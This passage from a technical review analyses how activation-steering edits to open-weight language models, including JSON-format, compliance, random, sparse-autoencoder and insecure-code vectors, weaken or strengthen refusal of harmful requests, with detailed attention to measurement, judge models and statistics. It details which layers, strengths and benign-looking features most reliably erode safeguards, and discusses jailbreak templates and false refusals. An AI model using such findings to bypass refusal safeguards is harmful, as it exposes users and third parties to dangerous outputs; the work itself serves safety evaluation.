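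attack success rate = unsafe answers to harmful requests / all harmful requests

false refusal rate = refusals of harmless requests / all harmless requests

Neither is informative alone. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0 and a false refusal rate of 100 percent.

JailbreakBench can supply both, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, one harmless request asks about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations, and its harmful partner asks for help with a fake charity. The pairing reveals models that react to keywords alone. Chao and colleagues concede that some of the harmless requests are borderline, so refusing them is not always a mistake.

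XSTest tests for false refusals caused by wording. It has 250 harmless questions containing words that could be alarming in other contexts, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions made by slightly changing the harmless ones. All the questions are short and in English. Röttger and colleagues caution that XSTest can reveal particular weaknesses, but a good result doesn't establish that a model is strong in general. They also caution that the unsafe questions are not a comprehensive safety test.

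*OR-Bench* (2024) is far larger, with 80,000 prompts. It generated toxic requests, rewrote each into five prompts and kept those that a moderation step classed as safe. Its hard subset contains about 1,000 safe prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused, so a high refusal rate on this subset does not mean that a model refuses ordinary requests equally often.

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) describes PHTest as a set of 3,260 "pseudo-harmful" prompts, which look harmful but are not. In Goyal and Daumé's tests, unedited Llama 3.1 8B refused 16 percent of their PHTest sample and 57 percent of the hard OR-Bench prompts, so a false refusal rate means little without the name of the test set.

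### Phrase matching and judge models

Arditi and colleagues detected refusals by phrase matching, which searches replies for stock phrases and takes less effort than any other method. Röttger and colleagues compared it with reading every reply. On their unsafe questions, readers found that Mistral 7B without a system prompt refused 36 percent fully or partly, but phrase matching put the rate at only 7.5 percent. On the harmless questions, phrase matching overcounted GPT-4's refusals, at 13.2 percent compared with the readers' 8.4 percent. One answer it wrongly counted as a refusal was about a dead hamster and began with condolences.

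Such errors matter more under steering. Steering towards warmth may add apologies and steering towards confidence may remove them, so the refusal count can change even if the model refuses the same requests.

Alternatively, a second model can judge each reply. Chao and colleagues compared six judging methods with the majority verdict of three experts on 300 examples, 100 of them harmless items from XSTest. A false alarm is a harmless reply classed as a successful jailbreak, and a miss is a successful jailbreak classed as harmless.

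| Method | Agreement with experts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Even the best judge's errors can distort a low rate. If 4 percent of replies are truly unsafe, a judge with the error rates of Llama 3 70B would label about 15 percent unsafe (0.04 × 0.945 + 0.96 × 0.116). If the true rate rises to 10 percent, it would label about 20 percent unsafe. The measured increase of about 5 points is close to the true increase of 6, but both measured rates are far too high. The inflation is probably smaller in practice, since the test examples included many difficult cases and a plain refusal is easy to classify.

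Judge models can also refuse to classify a reply. GPT-4 refused to classify 11 of Mistral's most harmful replies, and Röttger and colleagues counted those replies as compliance.

The judge's instructions can also affect the results. Li and colleagues told their judge to ignore an agreeable opening and examine what followed, but also to class an otherwise harmless answer as jailbroken if it contained misleading information. Hallucination was one of the traits they steered, so under this rule a vector that makes a model invent facts could raise the attack success rate without making any answer more dangerous.

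Agreement between two judge models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Ong and colleagues' two judges had a rank correlation of 0.93 on the replies both scored. But when one of the researchers rated replies for 15 traits without seeing the judge's scores, the correlation reached their threshold of 0.70 for only four traits, including detection of harmful intent. Reading a sample of replies from both the edited and the unedited run, without knowing which is which, is a sensible precaution.

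### Sampling error

Suppose 4 of 100 harmful requests get unsafe answers without an edit, and 10 of 100 different requests do with it. The pooled rate is 14/200 = 0.07, and the standard test for two independent proportions gives

z = (0.10 − 0.04) / √(0.07 × 0.93 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.7

The usual threshold at the 5 percent significance level is 1.96, so chance alone could plausibly explain the rise. Detecting a true increase from 4 to 10 percent with 80 percent probability would take about 280 prompts in each condition.

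The formula assumes independent samples, so it is wrong for most steering experiments, which use the same prompts in both conditions. The samples are not independent because some requests are easier to refuse than others, and this affects both runs alike. A paired test, such as McNemar's, uses only the prompts whose outcome changed and tests whether they changed in one direction more often than expected if both directions were equally likely.

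Quite different patterns of change can produce the same totals of 4 and 10. If six prompts went from safe to unsafe and none went back, the two-sided probability of a split that uneven is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. If nine became unsafe and three became safe, it is about 0.15. Only the first result is significant at the 5 percent level, so a paper needs to publish the outcome for each prompt, or at least the number of changes in each direction.

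Li and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts once each, always taking the most probable next token. One changed answer moves their attack success rate by a percentage point, so differences of a few points deserve little weight. Goyal and Daumé's 2,500 jailbreak cases are more informative, but they aren't independent, because each request appears 25 times and each jailbreak prompt 100 times.

For each prompt, Ong and colleagues took four samples at each of five strengths and fitted a line to the scores as strength increased. They then tested whether the average slope across prompts differed from zero. They ran 3,432 of these tests for Gemma 3 4B, and about 170 would pass a 5 percent threshold by chance if no edit had any side effects. They therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the results they report. Anyone who tries many traits, strengths and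 attacks and publishes the worst result also risks reporting a chance finding.

A statistically nonsignificant result does not establish that an edit is safe. Even if none of 100 requests gets an unsafe answer, the true rate could be 3 percent, since a rate that high would still produce no unsafe answers about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A confidence interval shows this uncertainty, which is lost when a result is reported only as "no significant change."

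### Absolute and relative change

If the share of safe responses falls from 0.55 to 0.25, it drops by 30 percentage points, or about 55 percent of its starting value (0.30/0.55). Goyal and Daumé describe a fall of this size as a 55 percent drop. The same change raises the attack success rate from 0.45 to 0.75, which is also 30 points but a relative increase of 67 percent.

Li and colleagues report increases in attack success of "up to 57%", but they subtract one rate from the other, so the figure is in percentage points and isn't comparable with Goyal and Daumé's 55. Absolute and relative changes are nearly equal when the starting rate is close to 1, as it often is for safe responses to plain harmful requests, and differ most when it is low. If attack success rises from 2 to 4 percent, it has doubled, but on 100 prompts that is only two more unsafe answers.

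## What unconstrained edits have done to refusal in experiments

Researchers have tested edits with harmless aims, such as making a model reply in a set format, as well as random vectors and vectors taken from a model trained on bad examples. With each kind, some settings made models answer harmful requests more often. The increase ranges from a few requests per hundred to more than half, and it depends heavily on the strength of the edit and on who judges the replies.

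### Edits with harmless aims

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) considered a developer who steers a model to make it more useful and whose users cannot access the edit. They tested two edits on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. The compliance edit was meant to make a model refuse fewer harmless requests. Its vector came from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusing and a complying reply, and they added it at nine layers with α = 1.3. The JSON edit was meant to make a model reply in JSON. Its vector is the mean difference in activations between 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They applied it at one layer, setting each activation's component along the vector to its average on the JSON requests.

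Both edits had their intended effect. The compliance edit lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests from 9 to 6 percent in Llama 2, from 2 to 0 percent in Llama 3 and from 18 to 1 percent in Gemma. The JSON edit raised the share of replies that were valid JSON by 6 to 13 percentage points.

The researchers then sent the models 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety test set, and labelled the replies with HarmBench's own classifier. With the compliance edit, Llama 3's attack success rate rose from 2 to 38.5 percent (an appendix gives 4 and 36 percent). The JSON edit raised Llama 2's from 0 to 11.5 percent. The compliance edit was a very poor trade for Llama 3, which answered two more of every hundred harmless requests but refused over thirty fewer of every hundred harmful ones.

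The compliance edit is a weak example of an unexpected side effect, though, because its vector is a refusal direction with the sign reversed, even if the instructions behind it were harmless. According to the appendix, Xiong and colleagues also tuned the edit's strength to give good answers to harmless prompts and a low refusal rate on harmful questions. When they built the vector from a mixture that included harmful requests paired with refusals, Llama 3's attack success rate was only 5 percent, so the choice of examples accounts for most of the damage to refusal.

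The JSON edit is a fairer test because a reply's format has nothing to do with harm. The size of its effect depends on the judge. On SorryBench, another set of harmful requests, the researchers measured refusal with a small classifier trained to detect rejections and with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B:

| Model | Judge | Refusals, no edit | Compliance edit | JSON edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Rejection classifier | 85% | 79% | 75% |
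| Llama 2 7B | Mistral | 90% | 83% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B | Rejection classifier | 25% | 11% | 23% |
| Llama 3 8B | Mistral | 86% | 30% | 83% |
| Gemma 7B | Rejection classifier | 85% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemma 7B | Mistral | 90% | 68% | 85% |

The two judges' refusal rates for unedited Llama 3 differ by 61 points. Mistral's figure is more plausible, given how few HarmBench requests Llama 3 answered. Refusal fell under both edits in all three models by both judges' scores, but the JSON edit lowered the rate by 2 to 15 points when the classifier was the judge and by only 3 to 5 when Mistral was. The classifier may simply be bad at recognising refusals written as JSON.

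### Opening words and internal resemblance

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Xiong and colleagues suspected that their edits did most of their damage in the opening words. They took 125 harmful replies that Mistral 7B had written to HarmBench requests and compared, token by token, the probabilities that the edited and unedited models gave to the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

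KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, with p from one model and q from the other. Suppose the unedited model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a token that begins a refusal and 0.1 to one that begins an answer. If the edited model assigns 0.5 to each, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. If it assigns 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is only about 0.01.

In Llama 3 and Gemma, the KL divergence was largest in the first few tokens and then dropped quickly under both edits. This peak was most pronounced on harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the edits move probability away from refusing openings, but KL divergence measures how much the probabilities change, not which tokens gain. The evidence for the direction of the change is a handful of example replies in which the edited models began by agreeing or by opening a JSON structure. A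 JSON edit that works has to change the first token, so a peak there would appear even if refusal were unaffected.

Without an edit, a linear classifier could tell harmful from harmless prompts by their representations at every layer of Llama 3. The researchers then used t-SNE, which flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions, and drew a line between the two groups at layer 30. Under the compliance edit, 60.8 percent of the harmful prompts landed on the harmless side, as did 58.2 percent under the JSON edit.

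Such pictures distort distances, and Xiong and colleagues present theirs only as an illustration. The percentages also don't match the changes in behaviour. The two edits pushed almost the same share of harmful prompts across the line, but depending on the judge, the JSON edit lowered Llama 3's refusal rate on SorryBench by 2 or 3 points, and the compliance edit lowered it by 14 or 56. So a harmful prompt can apparently come to resemble a harmless one in this picture without the model answering it.

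### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Automated jailbreak methods repeatedly rewrite a harmful request based on the model's replies. Xiong and colleagues tested one such method, Composition of Principles, on the HarmBench requests. Unedited Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 77 percent of them, compared with 95 percent with the compliance edit and about 89 percent with the JSON edit. The compliance edit raised Llama 3's rate from 73 to 93 percent.

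They call steering a "force multiplier" for attacks. Whether that is right depends on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as the share of safe responses lost. In Llama 3, the compliance edit raised the rate of unsafe responses by 32 points on plain requests (from 4 to 36 percent, in the appendix) and by 20 points under attack. It removed a third of the safe responses on plain requests (from 96 to 64 percent) and about three-quarters under attack (from 27 to 7 percent).

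The results for two other automated methods, PAIR and TAP, are much less certain because the researchers tried only 50 requests on one model. The compliance edit raised PAIR's success rate from 10 to 20 percent, or five more requests, and the JSON edit raised it to 14 percent, or two more. Neither increase is statistically significant if the samples are treated as independent.

Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern with simpler attacks in their audit of trait vectors. A vector for "self-awareness" raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's attack success rate from 4 to 42 percent on plain requests, and the rate reached 80 percent when they combined the vector with a simple attack.

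### Random vectors and sparse-autoencoder features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the activations of Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Falcon 3 and Falcon H1 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They edited one layer at every token of the prompt and reply except special tokens. They tested the models on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and used another model, Qwen3 8B, to judge the replies.

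With 1,000 random vectors per model, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers 17 percent of the time on average and Qwen2.5 7B 10 percent, compared with 0 percent without an edit. In Llama 3 8B, the rate ranged from 6 percent for requests for dangerous expert advice to 27 percent for malware. These figures come from the paper's first version, and its abstract gives a range of 2 to 27 percent. A revised version gives a range of 1 to 13 percent, so the 17 percent average for Llama 3 8B was probably too high.

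The judge counted incoherent replies as safe, so broken text didn't inflate the rates. People checked 100 replies that the judge had labelled unsafe and disagreed with six of the labels. Korznikov and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound because they didn't check how many unsafe replies the judge had missed.

These edits were very strong. The researchers made the added vector 2.0 times as long as the average activation at that layer for Llama 3 8B, and 1.5 times as long for Qwen2.5 7B. If the added vector is perpendicular to an activation and twice as long, the sum is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24 times as long as the original activation, and its cosine similarity with the original is 1/2.24, or about 0.45. Ong and colleagues, who limited strength to keep the text fluent, found that random directions hardly changed the scores they measured.

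Random vectors can also weaken refusal at less extreme strengths. In another test at a middle layer, Korznikov and colleagues used multiples of 0.75 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.5 for Qwen2.5 7B. At a multiple of 0.5, the edited activation still has a cosine similarity of about 0.89 with the original. Of 1,000 random vectors, 387 in Llama and 313 in Qwen each produced unsafe answers to at least five of the 100 requests.

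The researchers also tested 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that the company Goodfire had trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the first version of the paper, edits with these features led to unsafe answers 11 percent of the time on average. The most harmful features had labels that would not alarm a reviewer, such as "brand identity" and "physical positioning". The first version reported that 668 features each led to unsafe answers to at least five requests, and that the most harmful feature did so for 49 requests. The revised figures are 353 features and 35 requests.

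Korznikov and colleagues first concluded that sparse-autoencoder features are more dangerous than random vectors, by 2 to 4 percentage points. That comparison used identical settings but only one harmful request. Across all 100 requests, the revised count is 353 harmful features, slightly fewer than the 387 random vectors that met the same standard in the same model, though the two counts used different layers and strengths. The evidence supports treating interpretable directions as no safer than random ones at these strengths, but does not establish that they are more dangerous.

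Harmful vectors were also hard to detect in advance. The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, so a comparison with that direction would not have singled them out. A feature that produced an unsafe answer to one request usually had no special effect on others, even within the same category of harm, so testing a few requests reveals little. If a vector produces unsafe answers to 5 of 100 requests, a random test of 10 of them has a 58 percent chance of finding none.

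In a case study, Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with the "brand identity" feature through Goodfire's public steering service at default settings, and the model answered several harmful requests. It sometimes gave a disclaimer before complying, and a search for refusal phrases could count those replies as refusals. The researchers had picked the feature because it was among the most harmful in their earlier tests, so the case shows that an ordinary user could run into the problem but not how often that would happen.

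### Edits against hallucination and bias

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested edits closer to what a developer might want. They used five methods to steer Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to make fewer false claims or show less bias, and measured the effects on 18 datasets. To test refusal, they gave the models harmful requests from SALAD-Bench and used Llama Guard 4 to judge the responses. Before any edit, the attack success rate was below 5 percent.

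The clearest damage to refusal came from steering Llama 3.1 8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given. This edit left the model "partially jailbroken", more willing to agree with toxic statements and worse at moral judgements, even when the researchers applied it only to prompts that resembled the intended ones. But successful edits against hallucination generally had small side effects. Across all the edits, social behaviours such as flattery changed most, along with moral and political judgements, while reasoning scores barely changed.

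The benchmark's summary measure, entanglement, is a poor guide to refusal. It is the root mean square of the changes on all datasets outside the target. If an edit raises the attack success rate by 20 percentage points and leaves the 15 other datasets unchanged, entanglement is √(0.20²/16) = 0.05, or 5 percent. Squaring also removes the sign, so the same score could mean that the model refuses more. A low entanglement score is therefore no evidence that refusal survived, and users of the benchmark should check the refusal results separately.

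Siu and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, removing the refusal direction and measuring other behaviours. Nearly all of them changed, and the models flattered users more and did more to prolong conversations. Agreement with toxic statements rose sharply in Llama but hardly changed in Qwen, so removing refusal does not necessarily make a model worse in every other respect.

### Vectors from a badly trained model

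Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an activation edit could transfer the effect to a model without the bad training. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 coding prompts. They used the average difference in activations as the steering vector and added it to the original model with α = 3.

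They tested the models on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini scored the replies, and a reply counted only if it was both harmful and coherent. The table gives the percentage of such replies:

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Edited | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
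| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The edited model gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned one in every comparison. Its answers also contained less of the stray programming content that the fine-tuned models tended to carry over from their training. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be a more severe risk than fine-tuning.

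The comparison doesn't match the two interventions in size, though. At α = 1, the edit reproduces the average change that fine-tuning made at the edited layers, and at α = 3 it triples that change. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, α = 1 produced harmful answers to only 0.3 percent of requests. But fine-tuning can alter activations at every layer, while the edit directly changes only a few, so the two aren't equally matched at α = 1 either. The table shows that a strong edit can do more damage than the training it came from, but not which method is more dangerous when both change the intended behaviour equally.

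These vectors also had a harmful origin, unlike a vector for JSON. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips had similar effects, but vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code produced no comparable increase. Cao and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not show that steering is unsafe in itself.

### Strength, layer and model family

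More strength does not always mean more unsafe answers. In a test of strength on Qwen3.5 27B, Cao and colleagues found these rates of harmful and coherent answers:

| α | Harmful and coherent answers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 2.5 | 37.4% |
| 3 | 12.8% |
| 5 | 0% |

Only 4 of the 313 replies at α = 5 were coherent enough to count, so the zero there is not a recovery of refusal. (The rate at α = 3 is about half the 23.3 percent in the main results, so the two runs must have differed in some other setting.) Korznikov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with random vectors. On a single harmful request, Falcon 3 7B gave the most unsafe answers, 4 percent, at a multiple of 1.0, while Llama 3 8B needed a multiple of 2.0 to reach 8 percent. Someone who tests only one strong setting may record a low rate and miss a much higher rate at a weaker setting.

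Limiting how much an edit changes a model's output on harmless prompts reduces side effects somewhat. Siu and colleagues normally discarded any setting that changed the next-token probabilities on harmless instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without that filter, edits meant to reduce hallucination worked better, but the side effects often more than doubled.

Middle layers were the most vulnerable. With random vectors in Llama 3 8B, the rate of unsafe answers peaked at layer 15 of 32 and fell sharply in late layers. In Qwen3.5 27B, which has 64 layers, Cao and colleagues did the most damage by editing layers 22 to 25. They report almost no effect from editing only layers 24 and 25, and infer that later layers are safe. But those two layers are also in the most damaging group, so the smaller effect could equally be due to editing fewer layers.

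No model family was consistently robust. Random vectors affected Llama 3 8B more than Qwen2.5 7B, whereas the insecure-code vector affected Qwen2.5 32B far more than Llama 3.1 8B. The compliance edit of Xiong and colleagues lowered Llama 2's refusal rate on SorryBench by only 6 or 7 points, much less than it lowered Gemma's or Llama 3's. Larger models were not clearly more robust. Among the three Qwen3.5 models, the smallest gave the fewest harmful answers under the edit on both test sets.

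### Edits that made models refuse more

Some edits instead reduce unsafe answers. In the audit by Li and colleagues, steering towards certain traits lowered the attack success rate by up to 50 percentage points. A drop that large is possible only if the unedited model gave unsafe answers to at least half the requests, so refusal was already failing in that condition.

Edits that strengthen refusal can also make a model worse at other tasks or make it refuse harmless prompts. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, amplifying the features that mediate refusal made the model more resistant to both single-message and multi-message jailbreaks but lowered its scores on several benchmark tasks. Siu and colleagues didn't test adding the refusal direction because, they said, it is known to make models refuse every prompt. That claim is too broad for weak edits, since the COSMIC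 experiments found that a strength of 1 lowered attack success in weakened models with few extra false refusals.

It is much less clear how often an edit with an unrelated aim causes false refusals, because most of these experiments could not have detected them. Korznikov and colleagues and Cao and colleagues measured refusal only on harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues counted refusals of harmless requests, but reported them for the compliance edit, which was meant to reduce them.

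### Which models the evidence covers

All the models that Xiong, Korznikov, Siu, Cao and their colleagues edited have openly available weights. Outsiders can't edit a closed model's activations without access to them, so its developer would have to run or permit such tests. The largest models in these experiments have 70 billion parameters, and most of the detailed results come from models with 7 to 9 billion.

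Most of the models are also old by 2026 standards. Xiong and colleagues' results on JSON and compliance all come from Llama 2, Llama 3 and the first Gemma generation. The newest models, Qwen3.5, had near-perfect refusal before editing, but the insecure-code vector still reduced it. That vector came from deliberately bad training, though, so applying the rates for JSON or random vectors to a recent model would still be a guess.

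## Why an edit aimed at something else reaches refusal

A steering vector for flattery or output format can affect refusal in several ways. It may already have a component along a direction that refusal depends on, or later layers may give it one. The edit may also be so large that the rest of the model no longer processes the activation normally. Two studies from 2026 tested the first explanation and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

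### Overlap with the refusal direction

Suppose activations have three entries, the refusal direction is r = (1, 0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the component along r is above 3. A harmful prompt scores 5, so the model refuses it. Someone then adds a vector for an unrelated trait, v = (−0.28, 0.96, 0), with strength α = 8. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product, −0.28, is also their cosine similarity. The new score is

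5 + 8 × (−0.28) = 5 − 2.24 = 2.76

The score is now below 3, and the model answers, even though v lies mostly along the second entry. The edit moves the activation by 7.68 along that entry and by only 2.24 along r. The part along r makes up about 8 percent of v's squared length (0.28² ≈ 0.08).

A vector meant to change something else can overlap with the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports that a persona vector, which changes the character a model adopts, had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model. The similarities for a random vector were all below 0.05 in magnitude.

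The toy case also implies that reversing the edit should strengthen refusal, including for harmless prompts. With α = −8, a harmless prompt that scores 1 rises to 3.24, and the model refuses it. A jailbreak should also make the model more sensitive to the edit. If a jailbreak has already lowered the harmful prompt's score to 3.5, α = 2 brings it below 3, whereas the same request without the jailbreak needs an α above 7.1.

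### Nine trait vectors tested on harmful requests

Li and colleagues examined nine trait vectors in six models. The traits included sycophancy, openness, survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They sent each model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, first on their own and then with two simple jailbreak templates, prefix injection and refusal suppression.

Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the vector, model and attack. On plain requests it usually changed the rate by less than 15 points, although the self-awareness vector had a much larger effect on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a jailbreak added, increases often exceeded 30 points. This pattern fits the toy case, but it also fits any other explanation in which the jailbreak brings requests close to the point where refusal fails.

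Vectors for sycophancy, openness and self-awareness generally raised the attack success rate, while vectors for opposition to LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with other AI systems lowered it. Reversing the sign of the multiplier roughly reversed these effects, as we would expect if the vectors overlap with the refusal direction. Li and colleagues conclude that the cause is geometric and has little to do with what a trait means. This conclusion is too strong for some of the traits, since we would expect a model steered to please its users to comply more often.

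They then tested whether cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicts a vector's effect. For each vector, they measured how quickly the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the multiplier:

slope = (ASR at 1.5 − ASR at −1.5) / 3

If the rate is 60 percent at 1.5 and 15 percent at −1.5, the slope is 15 points per unit of multiplier. For each model, they fitted a straight line that predicts the slope from the cosine. The table gives R², the share of the variation between vectors that the line accounts for:

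| Model | Plain requests | Prefix injection | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

The paper's main text reports that, under prefix injection, cosine accounts for 85 to 91 percent of the variation in five models but only 2 percent in Qwen2.5 3B. This exception is weaker evidence against the overlap explanation than it appears, because steering changed that model's attack success rate by an average of only 1.4 points under prefix injection, which left little variation to account for. Cosine did predict the effects in the other two conditions.

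The fits are less precise than they appear because each line is fitted to only nine points. For Qwen2.5 7B under prefix injection, the correlation is −0.92, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −0.98 to −0.66. The cosines also form two groups, one positive and one negative, and a line through two groups can fit well even if cosine poorly predicts the differences within each group. Li and colleagues fitted the lines to all the vectors and didn't test them on new ones.

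They also report that the lines are steeper in larger models, and infer that those models are more sensitive to overlap. Under prefix injection, the coefficient on cosine goes from −37 in Llama 2 7B to −193 in Qwen2.5 32B. The coefficient shows no such trend on plain requests, where it is −22 in Qwen2.5 3B and −29 in Qwen2.5 32B. Cosine also ignores the vector's length, but an edit moves an activation along r by the cosine times that length times the multiplier. Longer vectors in a larger model would therefore make its line steeper even if the model were no more sensitive to a given movement.

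False refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests, also changed in the predicted direction. Li and colleagues measured them in the Qwen models under two vectors from opposite ends of the cosine range. As the multiplier rose, the self-awareness vector, which points against the refusal direction, made false refusals less frequent. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which points along the refusal direction, made them much more frequent. Two extreme vectors can't establish how well cosine predicts false refusals in general, but the second vector's lower attack success came with more false refusals.

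### What remains after removing the overlap

If overlap with r fully explained the damage, removing that overlap should prevent it. In the toy case, subtracting the part of v along r leaves (0, 0.96, 0), and the harmful prompt's score stays at 5 at any edit strength.

Li and colleagues applied this subtraction to each of their vectors and repeated the tests. The average change in attack success, counting rises and falls alike, shrank by only 11 percent in Qwen2.5 3B, 25 percent in Llama 2 7B, and 15 to 20 percent in the other four models. In Qwen2.5 14B under prefix injection, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

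They regard the reduction as causal evidence for overlap. It suggests that the removed part contributes to the damage, but they compared the vector without that part only with the full vector. A better control would have included the full vector scaled down to the same length. The missing control probably matters little, because at a cosine of 0.28 the subtraction shortens a vector by only 4 percent.

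It may seem odd that cosine can predict the effects so well when removing the overlap achieves so little. Both can be true if refusal depends on more than r and vectors that oppose r tend to oppose the rest of it too. Suppose refusal depends on the sum of the first and third entries, but the estimated direction includes only the first:

| Vector | First entry | Third entry | Effect on refusal | Effect after removing the first entry |
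|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

If the three vectors have equal length, their cosine with the estimated direction predicts their effects perfectly. Removing each vector's component along that direction reduces its effect by only 20 percent.

Li and colleagues suggested this explanation, citing evidence that refusal has several dimensions, but didn't test it. It is plausible because *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* and other work found that more than one direction can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed refusal directions from 11 sets of prompts and found that the directions differed geometrically but had broadly similar effects when used for steering.

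The other explanation that Li and colleagues offer, also untested, is that later layers recreate a refusal-related component after someone has removed it.

### Side effects among 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues steered three models towards one behaviour at a time and measured the effect on all 67 behaviours in their list, which range from writing unit tests to showing empathy. Between 33 and 50 percent of the pairs of steered and measured behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect. The median size of these effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. About 64 percent of the variation followed a single pattern, in which an edit made replies either more elaborate or more terse.

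The researchers tested whether the cosine similarity between two steering vectors predicts how steering one behaviour affects the other. They fitted a line to the data with one behaviour left out, predicted that behaviour's side effects, and repeated this for every behaviour. Plain cosine similarity accounted for 6 percent of the variation in Gemma 3 4B, 1 percent in Gemma 3 12B and 19 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. The best of several modified versions reached 23 percent, but this overstates its predictive power because the best version differed between models and they could identify it only after measuring the side effects.

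Cosine is limited as a predictor of side effects because it is symmetric and side effects often are not. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs, and nearly all of these held up in further tests. This makes cosine less useful for predicting side effects in general. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a vector pointing against refusal weakens it, because that claim concerns only the vector's effect on refusal, not the reverse.

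The appendix tests the narrower claim. One of the 67 behaviours is "refusal strictness", which means declining, redirecting or heavily caveating a borderline request. If overlap explains the effect on refusal, vectors that point along the refusal direction should raise this score, giving a positive correlation. (The correlations that Li and colleagues report are negative because they measured unsafe answers instead of refusals.) After adjusting for strength, Ong and colleagues found these correlations:

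| Model | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.22 | −0.47 to 0.06 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.13 | −0.39 to 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.11 | −0.39 to 0.19 |

The intervals rule out a correlation strong enough for cosine to serve as a safety check, but they don't prove that it is zero. One analysis of a smaller set of 26 vectors in Gemma 3 4B gave a correlation of 0.24, so the result also varies somewhat with how the researchers compute it.

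### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies include Qwen2.5 7B, so differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict. On plain requests to that model, the results of Li and colleagues correspond to a correlation of about 0.96 between cosine and stronger refusal. Although the sample is only nine vectors, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.99, far above the interval that Ong and colleagues found, so sampling error is an unlikely explanation. Jailbreaks cannot explain the conflict either, because these requests did not use them.

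Many other aspects of the experiments differed:

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 harmful requests, plain and with two jailbreaks | 96 prompts in six sets, one set borderline-harmful, no jailbreaks |
| Vectors per model | 9 | 46 to 51 |
| Source of vectors | Two-choice questions, read at the answer letter | About 50 prompt pairs per behaviour, read at the last prompt token |
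| Refusal direction | Harmful minus harmless prompts, selected for its effect on refusal | Apparently the steering vector for refusal strictness |
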